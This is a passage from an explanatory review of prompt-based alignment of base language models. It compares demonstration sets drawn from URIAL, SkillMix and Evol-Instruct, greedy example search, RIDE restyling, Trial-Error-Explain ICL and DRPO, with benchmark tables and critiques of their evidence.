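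The largest model refused reliably with either set, and it did slightly better overall with GPT-4's examples. They scored higher in three of the four combinations of format and system text, by 0.02 to 0.07 points, mainly because the answers had more depth. With ChatML, they also scored higher than URIAL's standard prompt on MT-Bench (5.68 against 5.34) and on a test of using software tools (57.9 against 46.9). Those two comparisons changed the format along with the examples, so the gains may not come entirely from GPT-4's answers.

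The two studies seem to disagree about small models, since Llama-2-7B improved with Llama-2-chat's answers and got worse with GPT-4's. Much of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Lake and colleagues left out safety, and Llama-2-chat's answer about the stolen money contains a clear refusal anyway. For ordinary questions, the better explanation may be the one Song and colleagues proposed for ICDPO, that base models learn more easily from text close to their own. Unlike GPT-4, Llama-2-chat started from the same base model that received its answers. Testing this explanation would require comparing both models' answers to the same three queries, with the same base model, test questions and judge.

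## Drawing examples from model-generated datasets: SkillMix, Evol-Instruct and greedy search

Lake et al. and Huang et al. kept URIAL's queries and changed the answers. Zhao et al. instead drew whole examples, query and answer together, from two published model-generated datasets.

They hoped to close the gap between base models prompted with URIAL and models trained as assistants. On the first turn of MT-Bench, base Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 with URIAL's prompt, while Meta's assistant version scored 8.27. On the second turn, the scores were 5.31 and 7.73. Even base GPT-4 scored only 5.04 on the second turn with URIAL, while the GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 scored 9.03.

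They used a version of URIAL's prompt without a refusal. Its three examples cover renewable energy, a maths problem about selling clips, and deep-frying a turkey.

### How models wrote the two datasets

SkillMix is short for Instruct-SkillMix. Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Instruct-SkillMix*, had GPT-4-Turbo write its 4,000 examples as follows:

1. GPT-4-Turbo lists topics that people ask assistants about.
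2. For each topic, it lists the skills that a good answer requires and the types of query that might come up.
3. A program draws two skills and a query type at random. GPT-4-Turbo writes a query that calls for both skills, along with a response.

In one case the program paired "critical thinking and communication" with "literature and language skills", and GPT-4-Turbo wrote a request from an English teacher planning a unit on American literature. When the program paired the first skill with one about system design, the model wrote a request from an IT manager setting up an online workspace. A list of 500 skills gives 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 possible pairs, so the model gets a different pair almost every time. That should reduce the repetition that comes from simply asking a model for many examples.

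People wrote only the short prompts that run these steps, and the dataset cost less than $600. Kaur and colleagues admit the examples look impressive but "robotic".

Evol-Instruct comes from *WizardLM* (2023). It starts with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, which an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written seeds. In each of four rounds, GPT-3.5-turbo rewrites every instruction using one of six prompts chosen at random. Five of the prompts make the instruction a little harder, for instance by adding a constraint, and the sixth asks for a new and rarer instruction in the same field. The candle wax question might become "How do I get candle wax out of an antique silk tablecloth without using heat?" GPT-3.5-turbo also writes the answers. The researchers sampled 70,000 of the resulting 250,000 instructions.

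One of Evol-Instruct's filters rejects a new instruction if its answer contains "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words, because such an answer often means that the model struggled. This rule would also remove most short refusals. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that SkillMix doesn't address safety either. Someone who draws a demonstration set from either dataset would probably have to add a refusal separately, and MT-Bench scores wouldn't show that it was missing.

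### Three random examples

Zhao and colleagues kept URIAL's written rules but replaced its examples with three random ones from SkillMix, using five draws in total. On the first turn of MT-Bench, the random examples matched URIAL's on Mistral-7B-v0.2 and did better on Llama-3.1-8B. Three random examples from Evol-Instruct did worse than URIAL's.

Models wrote both datasets, but the SkillMix examples did at least as well as URIAL's hand-crafted ones, while the Evol-Instruct examples did worse. How well an example works therefore seems to depend more on which model wrote it, and how, than on whether a model wrote it at all. The SkillMix result also casts some doubt on the idea that a good set needs careful crafting, since nobody picked those three examples.

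The simplest explanation for the difference is that GPT-4-Turbo writes better answers than GPT-3.5-turbo. Kaur and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-v0.2 on sets of 1,000 examples. They compared the Alpaca examples with the longest answers against a variant of SkillMix whose skills came from existing datasets. They had two versions of GPT-4 write each set. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

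| Model that wrote the data | Alpaca queries, new answers | SkillMix variant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 10.1% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 19.6% | 27.5% |

Kaur and colleagues emphasize the differences between the columns, arguing that better queries get better answers from the same model. But the writer mattered more than the method on this measure, since switching to the newer writer added 9.5 and 12.5 points, while switching to SkillMix added 4.9 and 7.9.

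AlpacaEval 2.0 may overrate models trained on GPT-4-Turbo's data, because it uses GPT-4-Turbo as both the judge and the opponent. A model trained on 1,000 SkillMix examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet won only 25.5% of comparisons, compared with 38.5% when GPT-4-Turbo wrote the examples. But when Kaur and colleagues repeated some of the judging with Claude 3 Opus, their models had higher win rates than with GPT-4 as the judge, so a judge's bias toward its own model family doesn't seem to explain the high scores.

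Length is another possible explanation. About 50 SkillMix examples fill Mistral's 32,000-token context window, so each is around 600 tokens long, which is longer than URIAL's average example. MT-Bench doesn't correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, but Zhao and colleagues found a wider lead for SkillMix on AlpacaEval 2.0, which does. With Mistral, three random SkillMix examples won 12.5% of comparisons and URIAL won 8.2%. With Llama, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%.

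Bad answers can do a lot of damage, at least in fine-tuning. When Kaur and colleagues replaced 20% of SkillMix's responses with deliberately sloppy ones, the win rate fell from 36.2% to 24.6%, and from 31.6% to 0.8% for the variant that took its skills from existing datasets. These results are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' hope that faulty items still teach a useful format. In a prompt with three examples, one bad example is a third of the set, but none of these experiments tested its effect.

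### Adding more examples

Zhao and colleagues next increased the number of random SkillMix examples, up to 50 for Mistral and 250 for Llama. First-turn scores on MT-Bench rose until the prompt had between 10 and 30 examples, then leveled off. Llama's score fell slightly with more than 100 examples. Keeping URIAL's three examples in the prompt did not clearly change this pattern.

AlpacaEval 2.0, which has ten times as many questions, gave a similar result:

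| Random SkillMix examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 20 | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 30 | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

For Mistral, the first example brought about three quarters of the total improvement. Llama needed ten examples to get close to its best score.

Second-turn scores on MT-Bench, by contrast, kept falling as the prompt grew, until they were below those of the base model with no examples. Every SkillMix example has one question and one answer, so seeing many of them probably teaches the model that conversations never have a follow-up.

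Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up a response style from its prompt, but that the signal is too weak for it to benefit from many examples. A slightly different explanation is that the model learns from the first few examples to answer fully and politely, and has little left to learn from the next hundred.

More examples can keep helping on tasks where each one adds something new. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) had base Llama-3.1-8B sort banking queries into categories. With one to five examples per category, the model did little better than chance, and it was still improving between 50 and 70. The examples show where one category ends and the next begins, which the model can't know in advance.

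Extra examples help less on more general tasks. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) increased the number of examples from 8 to 250 or 400 on three maths and science tests. Accuracy changed by −4.0, +0.6 and −0.4 percentage points, and the model made more formatting errors. The paper concludes that very long prompts suit specific tasks better than general ones that a model is already well trained for. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, likewise say that language models learn well from a few examples but not from many. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy on hard problems rose at first as the prompt grew, then fell below the accuracy with no examples.

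Zhao and colleagues contrast the plateau they found with translation, where earlier work had found that many examples help. Translation probably differs only in degree. For languages with little training data, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) found that gains start to level off at about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples, far below the million that would fit in the context window.

### Searching for a fourth example

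Since random examples soon stopped helping, Zhao and colleagues looked for particularly good ones:

1. They drew 100 random SkillMix examples and added each one to URIAL's three, which gave 100 prompts with four examples.
2. They ran MT-Bench with every prompt, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and kept the prompt with the highest first-turn score.
3. They repeated this for a fifth and a sixth example, trying only candidates that had already scored above a threshold.
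4. They scored the winning prompts again with GPT-4, MT-Bench's usual judge.

This is a *greedy search*, which takes the best option at each step and never revisits earlier choices. It needs at most about 300 prompts, whereas trying every group of three from 100 candidates would need 161,700. However, it can miss three examples that work well together but not separately.

| Prompt | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Llama, MT-Bench | Llama, AlpacaEval |
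|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22% | 6.95 | 7.28% |
| One example added | 7.52 | 7.53% | 7.61 | 8.61% |
| Two added | 7.47 | 7.78% | 7.77 | 8.16% |
| Three added | 7.43 | 8.55% | 7.81 | 8.19% |

Adding a single example raised Llama's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. For both models, one added example matched the best score reached with any number of random examples, using a far shorter prompt. However, most of the improvement came from this first addition, and Llama still scored well below the trained version's 8.27.

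Some of the 0.66 may be luck, because the search chose the example by its score on MT-Bench's 80 questions and the table reports its score on the same questions. Suppose all 100 candidates have a true score of 7.2, but luck with these questions shifts each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The highest of 100 random draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the chosen example would score about 7.6 without being better than the rest.

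Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) calls it *context overfitting* when it comes from choosing prompts or examples, and shows that the necessary correction grows with √(κ/k), where k is the number of test items and κ measures how much freedom the selection had to fit them. Using four times as many test items would therefore halve the correction. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) had already raised this concern, arguing that earlier researchers overestimated what models learn from a few examples because they used extra labeled examples to pick their prompts.

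Using a different judge for the final score removes any gain that came from GPT-4-Turbo's particular biases, but the questions are still the ones used in the search. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends choosing a prompt on one set of data and reporting its performance on another. Zhao and colleagues did something like this with AlpacaEval, which the search had not used. Llama's improvement held up there, but Mistral's didn't. The example that added 0.52 points to Mistral's MT-Bench score lowered its AlpacaEval win rate, and only the prompt with three additions did better than URIAL.

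Surprisingly, none of the searched prompts came close on AlpacaEval to three random SkillMix examples, which won 12.5% of comparisons against GPT-4-Turbo when used with Mistral and 11.6% with Llama. The searched prompts still included URIAL's examples, which may have kept the answers in a shorter, plainer style that does poorly in these comparisons. If so, replacing those examples would have raised the AlpacaEval scores more than searching for a better prompt that kept them.

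Searching can also make up for a weaker dataset. When Zhao and colleagues ran the search for Mistral on Evol-Instruct, the three prompts scored 7.46, 7.69 and 7.68 on MT-Bench, which matched or beat most of the SkillMix prompts. Evol-Instruct's examples are worse on average, but the search only has to find a few good ones. GPT-4-Turbo, which selected the examples, may have mattered more here than the model that wrote them.

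The examples that worked well for Mistral didn't reliably work for other models. With a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, the MT-Bench score went from 5.19 to 5.56, 5.57 and 5.10 as the three Evol-Instruct examples were added in turn. With the much larger Mixtral-8x22B, it went from 8.28 to 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58. Anyone who changes the base model may have to search for examples again.

### Removing and swapping the answers

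On Mistral, URIAL's answers worked almost as well without their queries, but pairing queries with the wrong answers hurt performance. Zhao and colleagues ran the same test on Llama and on the six-example prompts from the greedy search, and also tried random answers. The table gives first-turn MT-Bench scores, which have a minimum of 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral, three | Llama, three | Mistral, six | Llama, six |
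|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Queries only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next query | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

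With three examples, the answers alone also bring Llama close to its score with full pairs. With six, leaving out the queries lowers the score by 0.41 points on Mistral and 0.83 on Llama, so the queries seem to matter more in a larger set. Some of that difference may be the winner's curse again, because the search picked the six-example prompts for their scores as full pairs, and there was no such search for answers without queries.

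Fine-tuning shows a similar effect. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained base models on responses alone, and the models still learned to follow instructions. They never saw in that training that "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" should be followed by a recipe rather than another request, so they must already have had some idea of this. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of training to study what a model has learned about instructions before alignment.

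Pairing queries with the wrong answers is much worse than omitting the queries, which still leaves the model with a series of good answers. When a question about renewable energy is followed by advice on frying a turkey, the model may learn to ignore the question. More mismatched examples make that pattern clearer, which would explain why Llama's score fell to 2.13 with six shifted answers.

A well-known earlier result had pointed the other way. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. The models still did much better than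 with no examples.

Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect, and how the input and label are laid out. The model can already distinguish a good review from a bad one. When the researchers replaced the labels with random English words, models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16 points.

They guessed that correct answers might not be necessary for open-ended generation either, but didn't test it. Zhao and colleagues came closest by using random answers from the same category, such as the solution to a different coding problem. With three of these examples, both models scored no better than with no examples, and with six they scored far worse. A solution to one coding problem is hardly ever an answer to another, whereas "negative" is at least a possible answer to any question about a review.

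Later work has also narrowed the original finding. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) flipped the labels consistently instead of making them random, which gives the model a wrong rule that it can learn. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5% because it followed the flipped labels, while small models mostly ignored them. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), newer models of several designs can also learn flipped labels, including some with little more than a billion parameters. Models today probably rely more on how a prompt pairs its questions and answers than those of 2022 did.

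### Examples with a follow-up question

If single-turn examples make a model worse at follow-ups, two-turn examples might help. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o existing single-turn examples and asked it to write a follow-up question and an answer for each. In the extended version of URIAL, the first turn of each conversation is Lin and colleagues' example, and GPT-4o wrote the second.

| Prompt | Mistral, turn 1 | Mistral, turn 2 | Llama, turn 1 | Llama, turn 2 |
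|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with follow-ups | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL plus three two-turn SkillMix examples | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |

The last row uses a line of text to separate the single-turn examples from the two-turn ones. Llama benefited a great deal, and its first-turn score also rose. With the extended URIAL, Mistral only recovered the score it had without any examples, and it needed the SkillMix conversations to improve further. Six two-turn SkillMix examples did no better than three. Both models remained behind their trained versions, which scored 7.21 and 7.73 on the second turn.

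### Decoding settings

All these scores depend on how the model picks its tokens. The *temperature*, T, controls how random the choice is. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 78%, 20% and 2%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token. *Top-p* limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p, and a *repetition penalty* makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

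Lin and colleagues ran URIAL with a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty of 1.15, but didn't discuss the effect of these settings. MT-Bench's defaults are no repetition penalty and a temperature that depends on the topic. Zhao and colleagues varied the temperature and top-p for Mistral-7B-v0.2. Without examples, the base model's score depended heavily on these settings, especially the temperature. With URIAL, its score was similar at nearly all settings, but not at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, which allows very unlikely tokens. The trained version scored about the same at every setting.

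The examples also keep the model from straying from the task when sampling is more random. An assistant that needs some randomness, perhaps to write several different stories, should therefore benefit more from examples than the scores at a temperature of zero suggest.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

A developer with a few dozen good examples could put them in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them. Zhao and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of SkillMix examples for each, then fine-tuned on all 4,000.

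With Mistral, prompting and fine-tuning had almost identical first-turn scores up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning's score kept rising beyond that. Fine-tuning worked with as few as three examples, though one might expect the model to memorize so few. With Llama, prompting did better between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. Evol-Instruct gave worse results than SkillMix with either method, so data quality matters for both.

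Fine-tuning on single-turn examples improved the answers to follow-up questions in the second turn, and with enough examples Mistral almost matched its official trained version. Putting the same examples in the prompt made those answers worse, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that prompting overfits to the style of the examples.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that models could generally apply new information more flexibly when it was in the prompt than when they were fine-tuned on it. The two results are compatible if they concern different abilities. A model can reason about a fact in its prompt, but fifty one-question conversations in the prompt also make it more likely to predict another one.

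In-context examples and fine-tuning also change the model's predictions at different points in a response. Zhao and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from base Mistral at each token of 25 SkillMix responses. With URIAL in the prompt, the predictions differed only over the first few tokens, much as Liu and colleagues found when they removed demonstrations partway through an answer. After fine-tuning on three examples, the predictions differed throughout the response.

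Demonstrations may do more harm than good for a model already fully trained as an assistant. With an empty prompt, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 7.92 on the first turn and 7.18 on the second. URIAL's prompt lowered those scores to 7.58 and 6.48. With only URIAL's queries in the prompt, the first-turn score dropped to 4.29, because the model sometimes also answered the example questions.

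## Having a model revise human-written examples

A builder who likes the substance of a published example but not its style can have a model rewrite it. Lin and colleagues restyled examples by hand for URIAL. RIDE, Trial-Error-Explain ICL and Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization use a model for some or all of the work. Only Trial-Error-Explain ICL starts entirely from human-written text.

### Who wrote RIDE's examples

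In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) wanted to measure which styles make a demonstration effective and then apply those styles automatically. They took candidate demonstrations from two published datasets, UltraChat for ordinary questions and SORRY-Bench for requests that an assistant should refuse.

UltraChat contains very little human writing. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, produced its 1.5 million conversations with two copies of ChatGPT, one playing the user and the other the assistant. ChatGPT also wrote the opening questions, many of them from its own list of 30 broad topics. Most of the human-written text is in 10,000 passages from the web, for which ChatGPT wrote instructions such as requests for a summary.

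People did more of the work on *SORRY-Bench*. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected unsafe requests from ten earlier datasets, had GPT-4 sort them into 44 categories, and wrote new requests for categories that had too few. Only 26 of the final 440 requests are identical to earlier ones. But SORRY-Bench has no answers, so a model had to write the refusals for RIDE.

RIDE therefore tests restyling only on answers that models wrote, so it can show how a style affects a demonstration but not what happens when a model revises a person's writing.

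### Value impact

Hua and colleagues ranked the candidates by *value impact*, the average change in a judge's score when one example is added to the prompt:

δ(c, v) = (1/|Q|) Σ [ v(P(q, c)) − v(P(q)) ], summed over the queries q in Q

Here c is the example and v is one aspect of quality, such as depth. P(q) is the base model's answer to q with no example, P(q, c) is its answer with c in the prompt, and Q is a set of test queries. The table gives invented scores for one example.

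| Query | Depth without | Depth with | Engagement without | Engagement with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing candle wax | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Planning a picnic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explaining the tides | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The value impact is (2 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 1.0 for depth and (−1 + 0 − 2) / 3 = −1.0 for engagement. The average over the two aspects is zero, even though the example changed the answers a lot.

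Hua and colleagues used 50 questions from just-eval-instruct and kept the rest for their final tests. An answer about making coffee in a French press, written as seven numbered steps, had the highest value impact for helpfulness (0.52) and clarity (0.85), but it lowered engagement by 0.70. A refusal to write insulting comments about a classmate raised safety by 1.95.

The researchers picked out four promising styles from five top-scoring examples like these: long answers, a human-like tone, a three-part structure (introduction, list and summary), and refusals that also offer useful advice. Five examples on different subjects are weak evidence, since the subjects could also explain the scores. The next experiment was a better test because it changed the style of the same examples.

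### What restyling changed

The researchers took the 20 pairs with the highest value impact from each dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite the answers. Each rewriting prompt contained an instruction, a worked example and the pair to rewrite. For the *combined* style, which is long, friendly and in three parts, the worked example was the turkey query from the later version of URIAL, answered in URIAL's style. GPT-4o was therefore probably imitating a style that people had copied from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

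The table shows the average value impact of the 20 examples in each style. The last column also includes factuality.

| Examples | Style | Helpfulness | Depth | Engagement | Clarity | Safety | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Original | 0.26 | 0.19 | −0.56 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Factual | Three-part | 1.19 | −0.42 | −1.63 | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Factual | Long | 1.60 | 0.42 | −1.47 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
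| Factual | Human-like | 1.24 | −0.57 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Factual | Combined | 1.69 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| Safety | Original | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 1.93 | 0.74 |
| Safety | Combined | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Safety | Refusal | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 2.19 | 0.80 |

For factual examples, the combined style raised the average from 0.18 to 1.02. More than a third of that rise came from engagement. The three-part structure alone made the model's answers more helpful but much duller, so the average did not change.

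For the safety examples, only the refusal style improved on the original's effect on safety, raising it from 1.93 to 2.19. The combined style lowered it to 0.31, and the three-part, long and human-like styles did even worse. The instruction for the combined style asks for a detailed list and doesn't mention refusing, so GPT-4o may have complied with some of the unsafe requests. It still refused the one about the classmate, but added eight tips for positive online behavior.

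The gain from 1.93 to 2.19 is hard to interpret because a model must also have written the "original" refusals. In the classmate example, the original and the refusal-style answer are identical.

### Searching for the best three

The 60 candidates were 20 factual examples in the combined style and 20 safety examples, each in both the combined and refusal styles. They allow 34,220 sets of three. Hua and colleagues ranked the candidates by average value impact, started from the top of the list, and swapped in lower-ranked examples one at a time. When several swaps in a row made a set worse, the program stopped trying to replace that example. Like the greedy search Zhao and colleagues used, this method is fast but can miss the best set.

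The search produced three sets of examples. One has three factual examples in the combined style: the French press, the environmental effects of mining, and the taste of durian. The other two replace the durian example with the classmate request, which one set answers in the combined style and the other in the refusal style.

To see whether the ranking mattered, the researchers picked 20 random pairs from the datasets, restyled them and ran the same search. They did this five times, and the table gives the average value impact of the resulting sets.

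| Set | Ranked candidates | Random candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Three factual | 1.32 | 1.21 |
| Two factual, one safety in the combined style | 1.45 | 1.35 |
| Two factual, one safety in the refusal style | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Random examples did almost as well as ranked ones once GPT-4o had restyled them and the search had picked the best three. Hua and colleagues concluded that ranking is necessary, but that seems too strong for a difference of about 0.1, especially since they measured it on the same 50 questions they had used for the ranking.

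Llama-2-7B did much worse with the original text of the top-ranked examples. It averaged 3.31 on the rest of just-eval-instruct with two factual examples and one safety example, compared with 4.16 with the RIDE set that includes a refusal. The search accounts for some of that gap, but restyling probably accounts for most of it.

### Small gains over URIAL

The next table compares two of the RIDE sets with URIAL. For the AlpacaEval questions, it gives scores from 1 to 5 on the five aspects other than safety, instead of win rates.

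| Benchmark | Base model | URIAL | RIDE, three factual | RIDE, with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-eval-instruct | Llama-2-7B | 4.15 | 3.95 | 4.16 |
| Just-eval-instruct | Mistral-7B | 4.50 | 4.55 | 4.60 |
| Just-eval-instruct | OLMo-7B | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
| AlpacaEval questions | Llama-2-7B | 3.99 | 4.08 | 3.98 |
| AlpacaEval questions | Mistral-7B | 4.34 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| AlpacaEval questions | OLMo-7B | 3.56 | 3.62 | 3.60 |
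| MT-Bench | Llama-2-7B | 4.70 | 4.93 | 4.74 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | 6.46 | 6.74 | 6.52 |
| MT-Bench | OLMo-7B | 3.53 | 3.85 | 3.61 |

RIDE's largest gains come from choosing a different set of examples for each benchmark. The three factual examples do best on benchmarks that put little weight on safety, but with them Llama-2-7B scores only 2.81 for safety on just-eval-instruct, against 4.42 with URIAL. A builder who needs one prompt for everything would choose the set that includes a refusal, which never beats URIAL by more than 0.13 points. OLMo-7B is a slightly unfair test because the researchers had to cut parts of RIDE's examples to fit its context window.

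Hua and colleagues argue that longer answers don't explain the gains, since their factual set sometimes beat another RIDE set that led to slightly longer answers. But all three models gave longer answers with the factual set than with URIAL. On the AlpacaEval questions, Mistral's answers grew from 197 to 277 words, and Mistral also had the largest gain. GPT-4o both restyled the examples and judged the answers, and model judges may give higher scores to answers in their own style.

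A different judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, checked the answers to a hand-picked group of MT-Bench questions with definite answers. When RIDE's factual set replaced URIAL, the share it marked correct rose from 20% to 27.5% for Llama-2-7B and from 32.5% to 42.5% for Mistral-7B. This is better evidence of a real improvement, but there were so few questions that the gains amount to only a few more correct answers.

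RIDE's main advantage may therefore be that it saves labor. GPT-4o can restyle examples about as well as Lin and colleagues did by hand, at least when it has a model answer to copy.

### Trial-Error-Explain ICL: keeping a person's own texts

Sometimes the goal is to match a person's style, as when someone wants a model to draft emails that sound like them. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) leave the person's own texts unchanged and have a model write comments on how its imitations fall short.

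They used 20 authors, half of them students who had written emails and essays and half of them journalists. Each author had twelve texts: seven for building the prompt, two for choosing its best version and three for testing. The prompt grows as follows:

1. The model writes a text for one of the seven tasks, with the author's other texts as examples.
2. The same model compares its attempt with what the author really wrote. It lists differences in length, structure, punctuation, word choice and so on, and decides whether the two styles match.
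3. If they don't match, a program adds the failed attempt and the explanation to the prompt, next to the author's real text and clearly labeled as inconsistent.
4. The process goes through the seven tasks four times. The researchers keep the version of the prompt that does best on the two validation texts.

One student argued that school officials didn't invade anyone's privacy by reading a public Myspace post about a planned shooting. The student asked blunt questions and answered one with a plain "No." With only the student's texts as examples, GPT-4o wrote "I hold the firm belief that they were not." With the failed attempts and explanations added, it wrote shorter sentences and asked "don't you think?"

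Cho and colleagues scored the imitations by giving GPT-4o five texts by the author and asking which of two new texts was closer in style. In trials, GPT-4o had identified the real author about 97% of the time. However, the 20 authors had been chosen because GPT-4o recognized them best, and accuracy was closer to 90% across all authors.

The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the imitation to the student's real text. A score of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

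| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| The student's texts only | 21.0% | 43.5% |
| With failed attempts but no explanations | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| With failed attempts and explanations | 31.0% | 54.5% |

About three quarters of the gain over the plain examples came from the explanations. Showing the model a bad imitation helps only a little without an explanation of what is wrong with it. On the journalists' texts, where the plain examples already did slightly better, the full method added only 2.5 points for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Claude.

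A finished prompt works only for the model whose mistakes it explains. GPT-4o scored 18.3% with Claude's prompt, worse than with the student's texts alone. Which model wrote the explanations made little difference, as long as they were about the mistakes of the model being prompted.

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet are both trained assistants. When Cho and colleagues tried weaker assistants, Mistral-7B-Instruct and GPT-4o mini, the models kept writing in the style of the labeled failures. A small base model would probably have the same problem. Bad examples are therefore risky for in-context alignment, even when they are clearly labeled.

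### Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization

Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, had a model rewrite both the demonstrations and the written rules. Their method, DRPO, started with sixteen examples, three from URIAL and thirteen written by GPT-4-turbo. Half of the queries were harmful requests and half were ordinary.

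For each query q, GPT-4-turbo picked two to five criteria that suited it, from a list of fourteen that included empathy, conciseness and admitting limitations. It could also propose new ones. It then scored the response σ on each criterion, and the reward was the average:

R(σ) = (1/|R_q|) Σ r(σ), summed over the chosen criteria r in R_q

An answer about candle wax that scored 5 for clarity, 4 for helpfulness and 3 for factuality would have a reward of 4. GPT-4-turbo also wrote feedback and used it to revise the response, five times for each example.

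Singla and colleagues call this a search, but for the examples they set it to produce one revision at a time and keep the last, so a revision that made the answer worse would have stayed in unless a later one fixed it. For the rules, by contrast, the program started from "You are a helpful assistant" and compared 120 versions for each model, testing them on sample queries with the revised examples in place.

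At the end, each new query came with the rules and the two of the sixteen examples most similar to it. The table gives average scores on just-eval-instruct, excluding safety. The trained versions had only a basic prompt.

| Base model | URIAL | DRPO | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.56 | 4.06 | 3.66 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.97 | 4.23 | 4.07 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.78 | 3.88 | 4.07 |

DRPO's lead over URIAL is wider than RIDE's, but Singla and colleagues changed more at once, including retrieving the demonstrations for each query. The largest improvement was in depth, which rose from 2.70 to 3.68 for Mistral, and longer answers may explain part of that. The URIAL result for Llama-3-8B is also doubtful. Its scores on all five aspects are identical to those printed for Mistral-Instruct with URIAL, which looks like a copying error.

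The revised examples mattered much more than the revised rules. When Singla and colleagues restored the basic rule but kept the revised examples, Mistral-Instruct's average fell only from 4.06 to 4.04 and Llama-2-70B's from 4.23 to 4.17. Without the examples, Llama-2-70B's average fell to 3.63. Choosing criteria for each query also helped, since Mistral-Instruct averaged 3.86 instead of 4.06 when the same six criteria were used for every query.

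Singla and colleagues left out the safety scores because every method scored high. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Hua and colleagues found that restyling harmed safety most. Singla and colleagues also describe DRPO as "self-alignment", but GPT-4-turbo rewrote the examples for much weaker models, so the examples for Mistral and Llama aren't self-generated.

### What a reviser keeps

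RIDE's published before-and-after texts show that restyling mostly added to the answers' substance, as it did with URIAL. The coffee answer keeps all seven steps and gains a water temperature and a summary. The durian answer originally began by saying that the assistant had no personal experience, then reported what people say about the fruit. The revised version drops that admission, greets the user, and describes the taste under five numbered headings, with new details such as a possible metallic aftertaste. It is livelier but less candid, and the judge did not score candor.

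Those originals came from ChatGPT. The best evidence on revising human writing comes from studies of writing assistants, but those studies didn't use the revised texts as demonstrations.

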